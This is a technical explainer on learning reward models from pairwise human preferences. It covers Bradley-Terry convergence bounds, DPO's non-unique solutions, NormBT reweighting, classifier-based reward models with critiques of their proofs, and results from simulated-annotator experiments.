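For the first part, it is known that a ReLU network with about M^(d/β) non-zero weights, ignoring logarithmic factors, can match any β-smooth function to within a constant divided by M. The resulting KL risk is about 1/M^(1+α). When lopsided pairs are rare (α = 1), the risk falls with the square of the error, as it does for an ordinary average. When they are common, small errors near a probability of zero add more to the risk, and it falls more slowly.

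The third part grows with the size of the network. It is about M^(d/β) / n, because a network with more weights can fit more accidents of the sample. The best choice of M makes the two parts equal:

1/M^(1+α) = M^(d/β) / n

Solving for M and substituting it back gives the exponent in the theorem. The condition on training keeps the second part no larger than the other two.

Sun and colleagues' contribution is to count the possible networks when one network has to score both responses. Their rate therefore depends on d, whereas applying the earlier theorem to the two embeddings joined together would have given a rate that depends on 2d.

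### From probabilities to reward gaps

A small KL risk means that the predicted probabilities are close to the true ones for most pairs. To get from there to rewards, Sun and colleagues invert the logistic curve. If the predicted probability is off by a small amount, the gap in reward is off by that amount divided by

p(1 − p)

where p lies between the true and the predicted probability. The divisor is 0.25 for an even pair and about 0.01 when one side wins 99% of the time. An error of one percentage point therefore shifts the gap by 0.04 near 50%, but by 0.7 if the prediction is 98% instead of 99%. This is the reason for the condition on lopsided pairs, and for Sun and colleagues' advice to compare responses of similar reward.

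*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) shows with an example how far such errors can spread. In two preference models, C has a 2% chance of beating B. A's chance of beating C is 98.01% in the first model and 99.99% in the second. Under the BT formula, A's chance of beating B is then about 50% in the first model and 99.5% in the second, so a difference of about two percentage points on one pair leads to a difference of almost fifty on another.

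Sun and colleagues conclude that with enough comparisons the learned reward converges to the true reward up to an additive constant. That constant can differ between prompts. Their bound limits only the average error over pairs like those in the training data, so the error can still be large on a small share of them. Fang and colleagues explain that a guarantee about rankings normally needs a limit on the largest error, which is harder to prove. An optimiser that searches for unusually high scores may well select exactly the responses on which the error is large.

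### How much data the rate implies

The smallest language model in Sun and colleagues' experiments produces embeddings with 2,048 entries. With α = 1, the most favourable case, and β = 2, the exponent is then −4/2052, or −1/513. To halve the leading term, a developer would need 2^513 times as much data, a factor with 155 digits.

The bound is also too loose to be useful for datasets of normal size. With n = 40,000, the number of labels in most of Sun and colleagues' experiments, φ is about 15.6, before multiplying by the logarithms and the unknown constant. A model that predicts 50% for every pair has a KL risk of at most 0.69, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the trained network does any better.

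Reward models may learn faster than this, because the theorem gives an upper limit on the error for the hardest function that satisfies its conditions, and the actual reward may be far easier to learn. For instance, the reward may depend on only a few directions in the embedding space, or the embeddings of real text may lie close to a surface of much lower dimension. If the effective dimension were 10, the exponent would be −4/14, and halving the leading term would take about 11 times as much data. An extremely smooth reward would also be easier to learn, but with 2,048 dimensions β would need to be about 410 to match that rate.

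So low effective dimension is the more plausible explanation for reward models' success, but Sun and colleagues do not prove a rate that depends on it. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) cites 2023 work on ordinary regression with data that lie close to a low-dimensional surface, but its own rate for preference data still depends on the full input dimension.

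The theorem also assumes fixed embeddings. This fits Sun and colleagues' experiments, where a small network scores embeddings from a frozen language model, but most large reward models adjust their embeddings during training. The theorem doesn't cover whether training finds good embeddings, though finding them may be most of what makes a large reward model work. It also requires training to come close to the best possible fit, which nobody can check for a large network.

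### Choosing the best response takes less than knowing every gap

Luo and colleagues study a question closer to the one about rankings. They ask how much true reward a system loses, on average, if it always picks the response with the highest learned reward instead of the best response. They call this loss the regret. Errors in the gaps between learned rewards do not add to the regret as long as the best response still ranks first.

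Their theorem uses a margin condition, which describes how clearly people prefer the best response. For a random prompt, the probability that the best response beats a given alternative by less than t above an even split is at most a constant times

t^(m / (1 − m))

where m is a number between 0 and 1. If m is close to 1, near-ties with the best response are very rare. If m is close to 0, the condition says almost nothing. For n comparisons, the regret is then at most of the order of

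n^(−β / ((d + 2β)(3 − 2m)))

apart from logarithms. Clear preferences can therefore make the exponent up to three times as large. The argument does not depend on neural networks. It turns any bound on the error of a learned reward into a bound on the regret, because a moderate error in the scores can only change the choice when the top two responses are close.

This fits the case for ranking but partly conflicts with the condition in Sun and colleagues' theorem. A developer measuring the gaps between scores wants few lopsided pairs, but the best response is easier to find when it wins clearly. Both conditions can hold, for instance when the best response wins 80% of the time, but they conflict at the extremes.

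The next table shows how many times as much data is needed to halve each bound's leading term when β = 2. The column for Sun and colleagues uses α = 1.

| Dimension d | Sun and colleagues: KL risk | Luo and colleagues: regret, m near 1 | Luo and colleagues: regret, m near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 128 | 2.1 million |
| 50 | 12,000 | 134 million | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| 2,048 | 2^513 | 2^1026 | 2^3078 |

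The columns measure different things, so we can't conclude from the larger numbers for regret that choosing is harder than estimating. Luo and colleagues also bound the effect of the sample more crudely, which halves the exponent for the squared error in the rewards.

A bigger difficulty is that their theorem does not really cover responses that appear only once. It assumes the same fixed list of actions for every prompt, and requires enough comparisons between these actions to link them all firmly together. This suits a recommender system that chooses between twenty films, but a language model writes new text for each prompt. If each response appears in only one pair, no comparisons link one pair to another, so the data fail the linking requirement.

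Luo and colleagues' experiments are small simulations with ten input dimensions, two actions and 16,384 training comparisons. As the networks grew, regret fell and then rose again, but a wide range of sizes came close to the best result. In another test, they replaced the win probabilities for 10% to 80% of the pairs with random values between 40% and 60%. Regret rose as they made more pairs ambiguous.

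In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) obtain a rate with a much better exponent for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They need on the order of 1/ε comparisons to come within ε of the best achievable value, which counts both the reward and the penalty. Halving the error therefore takes only twice as much data, whatever the dimension. The penalty makes this possible by limiting how far the best policy can move from the starting policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty has weight 1/η, the best policy makes each response between e^−η and e^η times as likely as the starting policy does. Data from the starting policy therefore cover every response the best policy might produce.

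The error bounds still depend on dimension. Wu and colleagues assume that the true reward belongs to a finite list of candidates, and their bounds grow with the logarithm of the list's length. If the candidates are all the settings of a network with a billion 16-bit weights, that logarithm is about 11 billion. Their online bound for general preferences also contains the factor e^η, which is about 22,000 when the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1 (η = 10). Like the other theorems, this one shows that learning from comparisons is possible in principle, but it does not explain why it works with tens of thousands of labels.

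### When several fits explain the labels equally well

Even with noisy labels and unlimited data, the BT loss may not have a single best solution. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model*, show that this causes trouble for DPO. In DPO the reward of a response is

β · log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where π(y) is the probability that the policy now gives to response y, π₀(y) is the probability it gave at the start, and β is again the price of the KL penalty. Training adjusts the policy until these rewards fit the labels.

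Suppose a policy can give only three responses, with starting probabilities of 40% for A, 40% for B and 20% for C, and that β = 1. People prefer A to B 73% of the time, and nobody has compared C with anything. The loss is lowest when the rewards of A and B differ by 1, so the policy must make A 2.72 times as likely as B. To the nearest percent, probabilities of 66%, 24% and 10% for A, B and C achieve this, and so do 7%, 3% and 90%. Both policies fit the labels equally well, although the second gives C, which nobody has judged, 90% of the time.

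Hong and colleagues prove that this happens whenever some response never appears in a comparison. A language model can produce an unlimited number of texts, so there are always such responses. It also happens when the comparisons fall into groups with no links between them. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has a unique solution when the set of responses is finite and each has a positive chance of being compared. The two results are compatible because the second assumes that no response is left out.

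To see whether this matters in practice, Hong and colleagues looked at the rewards that DPO gave to answers taken from other prompts. These rewards were not substantially lower than those for rejected answers to the right prompt, though they should have been far lower because almost nobody would prefer an answer to a different prompt.

Their alternative models the probability that a response is better than all others as proportional to e^r(y). In theory this has a unique solution, because the normalising sum includes every possible response. No one can compute that sum in practice, so their training loss instead contrasts each preferred response with the rejected one and with several answers to other prompts. This loss gave better results than DPO on public benchmarks, but needed more computation and memory.

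In a plain-language summary, Hong and colleagues call BT adequate for ordinary reward models and attribute the flaw to its use in DPO. This seems mostly right, because a separate reward model scores unseen responses from their features, and raising one score does not force it to lower others. But the labels can leave part of the scoring function undetermined. If the two responses in every pair match on some feature, that feature cancels out of the score difference and its weight has no effect on the loss. Features of the prompt always cancel when labellers compare two answers to the same prompt. If a developer collected only pairs of responses with equal length, the labels would not determine the weight on length, but the model would still apply some weight to it when scoring new responses.

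### Pairs with similar embeddings learn slowly

A unique best fit is of little use if training takes too long to reach it. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the BT loss adjusts the model more slowly on some pairs than on others, for reasons unrelated to how wrong the model is about each pair.

The last layer of a reward model computes a weighted sum of the entries of the embedding h. For a pair, the gradient with respect to these weights is the push described earlier multiplied by the difference between the two embeddings, h(preferred) − h(rejected). The push equals the probability that the model gave to the wrong choice. If two pairs both have a predicted gap of zero, the push is 0.5 for each. But if the embeddings in the first pair are ten times as far apart as those in the second, the first pair's gradient is ten times as large.

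Distance affects the predicted gap even more strongly, because the gap is the product of the weights and the difference between the embeddings. One training step on the last layer changes the gap in proportion to the square of the distance, so the first pair's gap changes 100 times as much as the second's. For the rest of the network, Xie and colleagues derive only an upper limit on the gradient, which is also proportional to the distance if the network is smooth enough. In their measurements, among pairs with the same prediction error, those with embeddings further apart had larger gradients.

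The distance between two responses' embeddings often has little to do with how important the difference between them is. The embeddings are far apart when one response refuses a harmful request and the other complies, but close together when two programs are identical except for one fatal error. In RewardBench, the reasoning category had both the smallest distances and the smallest gradients. The convergence theorem assumes that the reward changes smoothly with the embedding. It allows a large drop in reward over a short distance, as with the two programs, but such a drop makes the constants in the bound worse.

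The remedy, NormBT, multiplies the loss on each pair by

μ / distance

where the distance is between the two embeddings, and μ is a running average of the distance over recent batches. The weight depends on the pair but not on which response won. If the network can match every preference probability, reweighting therefore leaves the best fit where it was, and only changes how quickly training approaches it. For a network that cannot match them all, it also changes which errors the network accepts.

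Xie and colleagues trained two small models, with 2 and 3 billion parameters, on two datasets of 80,000 pairs each. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench in percent.

| Model and training data | Reasoning: BT | Reasoning: NormBT | Average: BT | Average: NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 75.4 | 80.7 | 72.3 | 73.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Unified-Feedback | 71.7 | 76.9 | 75.2 | 77.0 |
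| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 77.5 | 80.7 | 78.6 | 80.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Skywork | 67.1 | 74.6 | 80.3 | 81.5 |

Reasoning improved by about 5 points on average, while overall scores rose by 1 to 2 points. Some other categories got slightly worse. For the Llama model trained on Skywork data, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 83.8% on chat and from 89.9% to 88.8% on safety. On harder benchmarks, NormBT raised the average from 30.1% to 34.2% on RewardBench-2, but only from 50.8% to 51.3% on Preference Proxy Evaluations. Xie and colleagues also used the Gemma model trained on Unified-Feedback to pick the best of up to 402 responses, and NormBT led to better picks, as scored by a larger reward model.

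Without the running average, NormBT's accuracy on reasoning dropped to 65.0%, ten points below plain BT, because the typical distance between embeddings changes during training. Clipping large gradients, a standard way to limit extreme updates, raised plain BT's accuracy to 78.0%, about half the gain from NormBT.

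## Training for correct order with an ordinary classifier

The gaps between rewards are hard to estimate well from a dataset that contains each response only once. Sun and colleagues propose training only for the correct order and derive a simple way to do this with an ordinary classifier.

### The case for aiming at order

Neural classifiers are often overconfident: a network may report 99% certainty and be right much less often. People use them anyway because they usually pick the right class. Sun and colleagues see reward models in the same way. If r is the true reward and r̂ the learned reward, they ask only that

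(r̂(A) − r̂(B)) · (r(A) − r(B)) > 0

for any two responses A and B. The product is positive when both rewards put the same response first. If this holds for every pair, the learned reward is a monotone transformation of the true one. Its predicted preference probabilities may be wrong, but Sun and colleagues hold that optimisation will give the same result. They name two settings in which this is enough: choosing among sampled responses, and contextual bandits, where a system makes one choice in each situation and receives a reward for it.

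A and B may be answers to different prompts, so a single transformation has to fit all prompts. Ordinary preference data can't establish that one does, because people compare only answers to the same prompt.

### A guarantee for noisy labels

Developers never observe the true order, so they have to train on labels, some of which are wrong. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators make more mistakes on pairs whose true rewards are close. In their model, a label matches the true order with probability ξ(Δ), where Δ is the size of the difference in true reward and ξ is an increasing function with values between 0.5 and 1. The BT model, where ξ(Δ) = σ(Δ), and Thurstone's model are special cases. The assumption excludes the case Xing describes, in which annotators notice some differences more easily than others of the same size.

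The quantity that Sun and colleagues want to maximise is the model's agreement with the labels, meaning the probability that it ranks a random pair as the label does. (Pairwise accuracy on a test set estimates this.) Their Proposition 9 links it to order consistency, which is agreement with the true reward. Suppose the model disagrees with at most a share δε of the labels, where δ is below 1 and ε is below 0.15. Then, for all but a share δ of pairs, the probability that the model has the true order is at least

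(1 − ε) · ξ(Δ)² + ε · (1 − ξ(Δ))²

Suppose also that, for all but a share κ of pairs, annotators are right with probability at least

ε + √(1 − 3ε + ε²)

The model's order consistency over all pairs is then at least 1 − 4ε − κ − δ.

These conditions are very demanding. Since δε is below 0.15, the model must agree with more than 85% of the labels. A model that ranks every pair correctly agrees with a label exactly when the label is right, and no other model has a higher expected rate of agreement. If annotators mislabel more than 15% of pairs, no model can meet the condition.

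Real annotators probably err that often. The researchers who judged summaries for Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other 73% of the time. Two judges who independently pick the better summary with probability ξ agree with probability ξ² + (1 − ξ)², which equals 73% when ξ is 84%. If some pairs are easier than others, the average ξ is lower. So even a perfect reward model would match at most 84% of these labels. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025), the conference version of the same argument, simulates annotators who err on 5% to 38% of pairs and describes that range as realistic. The proposition can apply only at the low end of that range.

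The guarantee is also weak where it does apply. For a model that agrees with 99% of the labels, even the best choice of constants, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.2, guarantees an order consistency of no more than 60%. The guarantee is better than chance only if agreement exceeds 98.4%. A more direct argument shows that a model with 99% agreement has the wrong order on at most 2% of pairs. The annotators must be right at least 99% of the time, because their accuracy is the ceiling on agreement. The model can have the wrong order only where it disagrees with the label or where the label itself is wrong, and each happens on at most 1% of pairs.

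### A faulty step in the proof

The proof first correctly applies Markov's inequality to show that if disagreement averages at most δε, it can reach ε for at most a share δ of pairs. For the remaining pairs, Sun and colleagues put the model's agreement at no less than (1 − ε)ξ when the annotator is right and no more than ε(1 − ξ) when the annotator is wrong. They then multiply these terms by ξ and 1 − ξ respectively, add them, and present the sum as a lower bound on order consistency.

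This doesn't follow, because an upper bound on one term cannot establish a lower bound on the sum. The term shouldn't be there anyway, since a model that agrees with a mistaken annotator is also mistaken. The proof also counts the annotator's accuracy twice, which produces the squares.

The inequality is true all the same. The label is right with probability ξ and the model departs from it with probability below ε, so the model is right with probability at least ξ − ε. This is higher than the printed bound by

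(1 − ξ)(ξ − 2ε)

which is never negative when ξ is at least 0.5 and ε is below 0.15. With ξ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, for example, the simple bound is 0.85 and the printed one is 0.77.

### What a wrongly ordered pair costs

Training on noisy labels makes sense for a simpler reason, which doesn't depend on 85% agreement. Take a pair on which annotators are right with probability ξ. A model with the true order disagrees with a random label with probability 1 − ξ, and a model with the wrong order does so with probability ξ. The mistake therefore adds

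ξ − (1 − ξ) = 2ξ − 1

to the model's expected disagreement. If annotators are right more often than not on every pair, every mistake has a positive cost, and the order that best fits the labels is the true order. Annotators could err on 40% of pairs and this would still hold.

*Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*, by Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis, treats ranking in general as classification of pairs, and proves that the best possible rule picks the more likely label for each pair. When some score produces that rule, any strictly increasing function of the score produces it too, so this objective determines only the order of the scores. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) reports a similar result for ordinary classification, that minimising error on noisy labels is still a consistent way to learn the clean ones when the chance of a wrong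 label varies between examples.

The cost of a mistake depends heavily on the gap. With BT annotators it is:

| True gap | Annotators are right | Added disagreement if the model has the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 5 points |
| 1 | 73% | 46 points |
| 3 | 95% | 91 points |

If a model reverses 10% of all pairs, its agreement with the labels falls by half a percentage point when the reversed pairs are all near-ties with a gap of 0.1, and by nine points when they all have a gap of 3. Agreement with labels therefore mostly measures how well the model orders well-separated pairs.

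The same reasoning gives a usable replacement for Proposition 9. Suppose annotators are right at least 65% of the time on all but 5% of pairs. On the other 95%, ordering a pair wrongly raises the model's rate of disagreement with annotators on that pair by at least 30 percentage points. If the model's overall disagreement rate is 1.5 percentage points above the minimum, it has made such mistakes on at most 5% of all pairs. Even if it also gets the remaining 5% wrong, its order is wrong on at most 10% of pairs.

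In practice, nobody knows the minimum. A model with a pairwise accuracy of 74% may be nearly perfect or have a lot left to learn, depending on how accurate the annotators are. Developers can estimate the highest achievable accuracy by having several people label the same pairs. But repeated labels don't help if the majority is wrong about the true reward, as in the earlier example of a lukewarm majority and a strongly opposed minority. Then ξ is below one half, and a model that fits the labels better is more likely to have the wrong order.

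The amount of data needed is less alarming than for reward gaps. Clémençon and colleagues consider a rule that minimises disagreement on a sample of n items. Its expected disagreement exceeds that of the best rule in its class by at most a constant times

√(V / n)

plus a term that shrinks at the same rate. Here V is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns of answers the class of rules can produce. The bound still holds if each item appears in only one pair. Halving it takes four times as much data, although V may be enormous for a neural network.

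### The BT loss also teaches order

Gradient descent can't minimise disagreement directly. A small change in a network's weights usually reverses no pairs, so the count of disagreements stays the same and gives no direction for improvement. Developers therefore minimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss, such as the BT loss. A low enough BT loss guarantees a good order.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that the expected BT loss is a constant plus the average KL divergence between the true and predicted preference probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. Suppose a model has the wrong order on a pair for which ξ = 73%. It then predicts at most 50% for the response that people prefer, and this adds at least 0.11 to the loss. In general, a wrong order adds at least

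(2ξ − 1)² / 2

Averaging over pairs gives

excess disagreement ≤ √(2 × excess BT loss)

a bound that Agarwal (2012), in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses*, takes from earlier work on classification. An excess loss of 0.005 allows up to 10 points of excess disagreement, and an excess loss of 0.0002 allows up to 2. So developers who use BT are already training for order. They are also asking for accurate probabilities, which Sun and colleagues consider a potentially harder problem.

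The bound measures excess loss against the best prediction for each pair separately. When preferences don't fit the BT formula, no set of scores brings that excess to zero. In the earlier example, where people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% and B to C 90%, the best BT fit has an excess loss of about 0.05. The bound on excess disagreement is then 31 points, while the actual excess is 7, because the fit reverses A and B. *The asymptotics of ranking algorithms* (2012) shows that several convex losses on pairs can also fail to find the best order. A loss that weights each pair by the difference between the votes for each side avoids this failure, as long as average preferences contain no cycle.

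*Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) raises a separate difficulty, which exists even if people's preferences are perfectly consistent. The classical bounds compare a model with all possible functions, but any real class of networks can represent only some of them. Suppose everyone prefers response A to response B, but the two are so close in meaning that no network in the class can score them more than 0.01 apart. The lowest loss any of these networks can reach is 0.688. A network that scores both responses 0 has almost the same loss, 0.693, without having learned which is better. The difference in loss would be even smaller if the responses were more similar, so Mohri and Zhong conclude that no bound relative to the best network in the class can be informative for every dataset.

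This is a worst case, built from a dataset with a single pair. It also requires a limit on how steeply the scores can change, because a network with unlimited weights could separate any two different embeddings. Getting near-synonyms in the wrong order often does little harm, but the same problem may arise with two programs that differ by one fatal error. Mohri and Zhong propose requiring a minimum gap between the scores that grows with the difference in meaning between the responses. If the two programs are similar by their measure of meaning, the required gap will be small for them too.

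### Splitting each pair into a winner and a loser

The BT loss works on the difference between two scores, so swapping the responses automatically reverses the prediction. Sun and colleagues ask whether a model could learn this behaviour from data. They drop the subtraction and train a classifier on single responses:

1. Split every labelled pair into two examples, each consisting of a prompt and one response.
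2. Label the response that won 1 and the one that lost 0.
3. Train a classifier to predict the label from the embedding of the example.
4. Use the log-odds, log(q / (1 − q)), as the reward, where q is the predicted probability that the response won.

If A beat B, the pair adds

−log q(A) − log(1 − q(B))

to the loss. For example, if the classifier gives A an 80% chance of having won and B a 40% chance, the loss is 0.73 and the rewards are 1.39 and −0.41.

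The main attraction is convenience, since any off-the-shelf classifier will do, including gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees. Software for ordinary classification is also easier to find and use than software for learning from pairs. Sun and colleagues go further and regard a neural network as the only practical choice for BT, because BT has to apply the same function to both responses. That is too strong, since Clémençon and colleagues' framework covers RankBoost, a boosting algorithm that learns from pairs.

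To justify the method, Sun and colleagues use a union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one of two events is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. They apply it to agreement, stating that the probability that the classifier is right about both responses is at most the sum of the probabilities that it is right about each. This is true but doesn't justify the method, because raising the upper limit on a probability doesn't necessarily raise the probability itself. A classifier that guesses at random is right about each response half the time, so the limit is already 100%.

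The bound becomes useful when restated for errors. If the classifier is right about both responses, the winner has positive log-odds and the loser negative log-odds, so the reward ranks them as the label does. A disagreement therefore requires at least one error, and

P(order disagrees with label) ≤ P(error on the winner) + P(error on the loser)

Lowering the right-hand side does limit the disagreement on the left.

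Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, prove a matching result for the losses themselves. They were studying DPO, but the algebra works for any scores a for the winner and b for the loser:

(1 + e^−a)(1 + e^b) = 1 + e^−(a − b) + e^−a + e^b

The logarithm of the left side is the classifier's loss on the pair. The BT loss is the logarithm of the sum of the first two terms on the right. The other two terms are positive, so the BT loss is always smaller. In the example above, the BT loss is 0.15 and the classifier's loss is 0.73.

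The difference between the losses depends on where the scores lie relative to zero. If both scores are far above zero, the classifier's loss is large because the loser's score is too high, even when the gap between the two is right. Jung and colleagues therefore subtract from each score a running estimate of the midpoint between the winners' average score and the losers'. DPO needs this correction because its rewards are computed from the policy's probabilities, with no free constant to adjust. An ordinary classifier usually learns such a constant during training.

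### A worked example

Suppose three responses have true rewards of 2, 0 and −2. Annotators follow the BT model and compare every pair equally often. The best response beats the middle one 88% of the time and the worst one 98% of the time, so it wins 93% of its comparisons. With unlimited data and no restriction on its predictions, the classifier learns these win rates:

| True reward | Win rate | Classifier's log-odds |
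|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.93 | 2.6 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| −2 | 0.07 | −2.6 |

The order is right, but the gaps are 2.6 instead of 2. With these scores, the Bradley-Terry formula would predict that the best response beats the middle one 93% of the time instead of 88%.

The union bound greatly overestimates disagreement here. The classifier is wrong 7% of the time about the best response, 7% about the worst and 50% about the middle one, an average of 21%. With two responses per pair, the bound on disagreement is 0.42, but the actual disagreement is 0.09, all of it due to annotators' mistakes. The classifier can't see a response's opponent, so it can do no better than chance at predicting whether the middle response won a given comparison, but that response's place in the ranking is still clear.

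Jung and colleagues' bound is also loose. The classifier's loss averages 0.80 per pair, while the BT loss of the same scores is 0.29 and the lowest possible BT loss is 0.27. Measured by BT loss, the classifier's scores are thus almost as good as the true rewards, which does not follow from either bound.

### Why the classifier keeps the order

The explanation is that better responses win more often. If all responses face the same opponents, a response with reward r has the win rate

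w(r) = average of σ(r − r(C)) over all opponents C

Every term in the average rises with the reward r, so the win rate and its log-odds rise too. The same argument works for any pattern of noise in which a higher reward means a better chance of winning against each opponent, not just for the logistic curve.

In the worked example, the responses had slightly different opponents because none was compared with itself. Adding one imaginary comparison between each response and an identical copy, which the response wins half the time, gives every response the same three opponents. The win rates become 0.79, 0.50 and 0.21. Their order cannot change, because each rate moves the same fraction of the way towards one half.

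The log-odds are now 1.3, 0 and −1.3. A true gap of 2 became 2.6 under one set of opponents and 1.3 under another, although the responses and annotators were the same. With common opponents the classifier never stretches gaps. A small rise in true reward raises the log-odds by the fraction

1 − variance / (w(1 − w))

of that rise, where the variance is that of the response's chance of winning across its opponents. The more uneven the opposition, the more the gap shrinks.

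Sun and colleagues offer a different link between the two kinds of score. Using Jensen's inequality, which relates the average of a curved function to the function of the average, they show that the log-odds of winning are at least

r(y) − log(average strength of the opponents)

where strength is again u = e^r. They conclude that classifier scores are upper bounds on BT rewards, after a constant shift. This alone doesn't prove that the order is right. A set of lower limits on the log-odds is compatible with any order, because a poor response could exceed its limit by more than a good one. With the three common opponents above, the limits are 0.96, −1.04 and −3.04. The best response exceeds its limit by 0.4 and the worst by 1.7. The order survives because the win rate rises with the reward, which Jensen's inequality does not show. The shift is also the same for all responses only if they face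 the same opponents, so the bound needs that assumption as well.

Real classifiers don't learn win rates exactly. Agarwal shows that small errors have limited consequences: if half the examples are winners, the chance of scoring a random winner below a random loser exceeds the lowest possible value by at most

2.83 × √(excess classifier loss)

An excess loss of 0.0001 therefore adds at most 2.8 percentage points. The winner and the loser in this result are drawn independently from the whole dataset, so they may not have been compared with each other.

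In one case the classifier recovers BT rewards exactly, including the gaps. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if winners and losers are statistically independent given the prompt, preferences follow the BT formula with the reward

log(p₊(y) / p₋(y))

where p₊(y) and p₋(y) are the probabilities that a random winner and a random loser are the response y. With equal numbers of each, this is also what the classifier's log-odds converge to. A developer can create such data by taking winners from a strong generator and losers from a weak one, though the reward then measures how typical a response is of the strong generator. The condition fails when people compare two samples from the same policy, because the better one tends to win and the two results depend on each other. This is why the gaps in the worked example were wrong.

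### When responses face different opponents

Without common opponents, the classifier can learn the wrong order even from perfect data. Suppose response A has a reward of 1 and is compared only with responses that have a reward of 3. It wins 12% of the time. Response B has a reward of 0, is compared only with responses that have a reward of −2, and wins 88% of the time. The classifier gives A a score of −2 and B a score of 2, even though A is the better response.

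More labels of the same kind would only make the classifier more certain. BT accounts for the opponents and can recover the right order if other comparisons or shared features of the responses connect the two groups.

For a standard dataset, developers draw both responses to a prompt from the same policy. All responses to that prompt then face the same distribution of opponents, so the classifier can learn their order. This can fail when developers choose pairs by quality. Sun and colleagues advise comparing responses of similar reward, but this would not work if taken too far. If every response met opponents with rewards half a point higher and half a point lower equally often, every response would win 50% of the time and the classifier would learn nothing. Similarly, a chess grandmaster and a beginner may each win half their games against players of their own level, so a rating has to depend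 on who the opponents were.

The quality of the opposing answers also differs between prompts. A mediocre answer will mostly lose if the policy usually does well on that prompt, while a bad answer may mostly win if the policy usually fails. The classifier's score therefore reflects how an answer compares with other answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't give the order across prompts that Sun and colleagues ask for. BT trained on same-prompt pairs can't learn that order either.

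Jung and colleagues describe a worse version of this problem in data where users rate single answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. If a model writes well but codes badly, most of the approved answers will be writing and most of the rejected ones will be code. If 80% of approvals and 20% of rejections concern writing, and there are equal numbers of each, a classifier that uses only the topic would score every piece of writing 1.39 and every program −1.39. Jung and colleagues correct for this by reweighting the rejected answers. In this example, a rejected piece of writing would get a weight of 4 and a rejected program a weight of 1/4. In practice, they estimate the weights with a small model trained on the prompts. Splitting labelled pairs avoids the problem because every prompt then supplies one winner and one loser.

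Even then, the classifier lacks a benefit of BT's subtraction, which cancels whatever the two responses have in common. Suppose half the posts in a summarisation dataset are short and get summaries with two and three key facts, while the other half are long and get summaries with five and six. Labellers prefer the fuller summary 73% of the time for both kinds of post. With the number of facts as its only feature, BT again learns a weight of 1.0 per fact. A logistic classifier with the same feature learns only 0.19, because summaries with five facts usually lose and those with three usually win. It still ranks the fuller summary higher in every pair, but the signal is weaker, so a small, noisy sample could more easily reverse the ranking. A classifier that also takes the post as input can learn how many facts its summaries usually contain, so the embedding needs to represent the prompt as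 well as the response.

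## How Bradley-Terry, classifier and other training losses compare in experiments

In theory, both the BT loss and the classifier can learn the right order when all responses to a prompt are compared against similar opponents. Theory does not settle which learns it better from a limited number of noisy labels. Sun and colleagues compared the two in over 12,000 training runs. Other researchers have compared BT with losses that use ratings or graded preferences.

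### How the 12,000 runs worked

To measure success, Sun and colleagues needed to know the true reward of every response. They therefore replaced human annotators with existing reward models, which they call golden reward models. Each run had five steps:

1. A language model writes ten responses to each of about 42,000 training prompts, and 500 responses to each of about 2,300 test prompts.
2. A simulated annotator compares two responses to the same training prompt. If their golden rewards differ by Δ, the annotator picks the better one with probability σ(βΔ). As in Xing's model, β measures how much of the difference gets through to the label.
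3. Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, converts each prompt and response into an embedding. Its weights stay fixed.
4. A reward model trains on the embeddings and labels.
5. For each test prompt, the trained reward model picks the best of the 500 responses. The golden reward model scores the pick, and the result is the improvement over the language model's ordinary responses.

Sun and colleagues took responses from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, and from a version of each that they had fine-tuned on GPT-4's answers. The prompts came from the Helpful and Harmless halves of HH-RLHF. They also varied the noise (six values of β), the number of labels (5,000, 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000) and the way they paired responses (three methods). They trained three kinds of reward model and repeated everything with five random seeds, for a total of 12,960 runs.

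The three reward models were a BT network, a classifier network with the same layers, and a classifier built with LightGBM, a library for gradient-boosted trees. Only the comparison between the two networks isolates the effect of the loss, because the LightGBM classifier is also a different type of model.

Frozen embeddings made this many runs feasible. Together, the runs take about 6,000 hours on one processor core, or 50 hours on a 128-core machine. In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) recommend the same approach to researchers without GPUs.

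### Classifiers led when labels were noisy

With the default noise (β = 1), both classifiers generally picked better responses than the BT network. They also outperformed it at every dataset size and improved more steadily as the number of labels grew. Sun and colleagues show the size of the advantage only in charts.

The result depended on how often the simulated annotators made mistakes:

| β | Wrong labels, Harmless | Wrong labels, Helpful | Which did better |
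|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37% | 38% | Classifiers, in general |
| 0.7 | 33% | 34% | Classifiers, in general |
| 1 | 28% | 30% | Classifiers, in general |
| 3 | 14% | 14% | BT, or about equal |
| 5 | 9% | 9% | BT, or about equal |
| 10 | 5% | 5% | BT, or about equal |

Sun and colleagues claim a clear lead for BT only when fewer than 10% of labels are wrong, so the main comparison used a noise level that favours the classifier. Human labels may well be cleaner. The rate at which researchers agreed when comparing summaries for Stiennon and colleagues suggests that they erred on at least 16% of pairs. That is just above the 14% at which BT was at least as good, and well below the 28% at which classifiers usually led. The experiments do not show which loss would do better with annotators of that quality.

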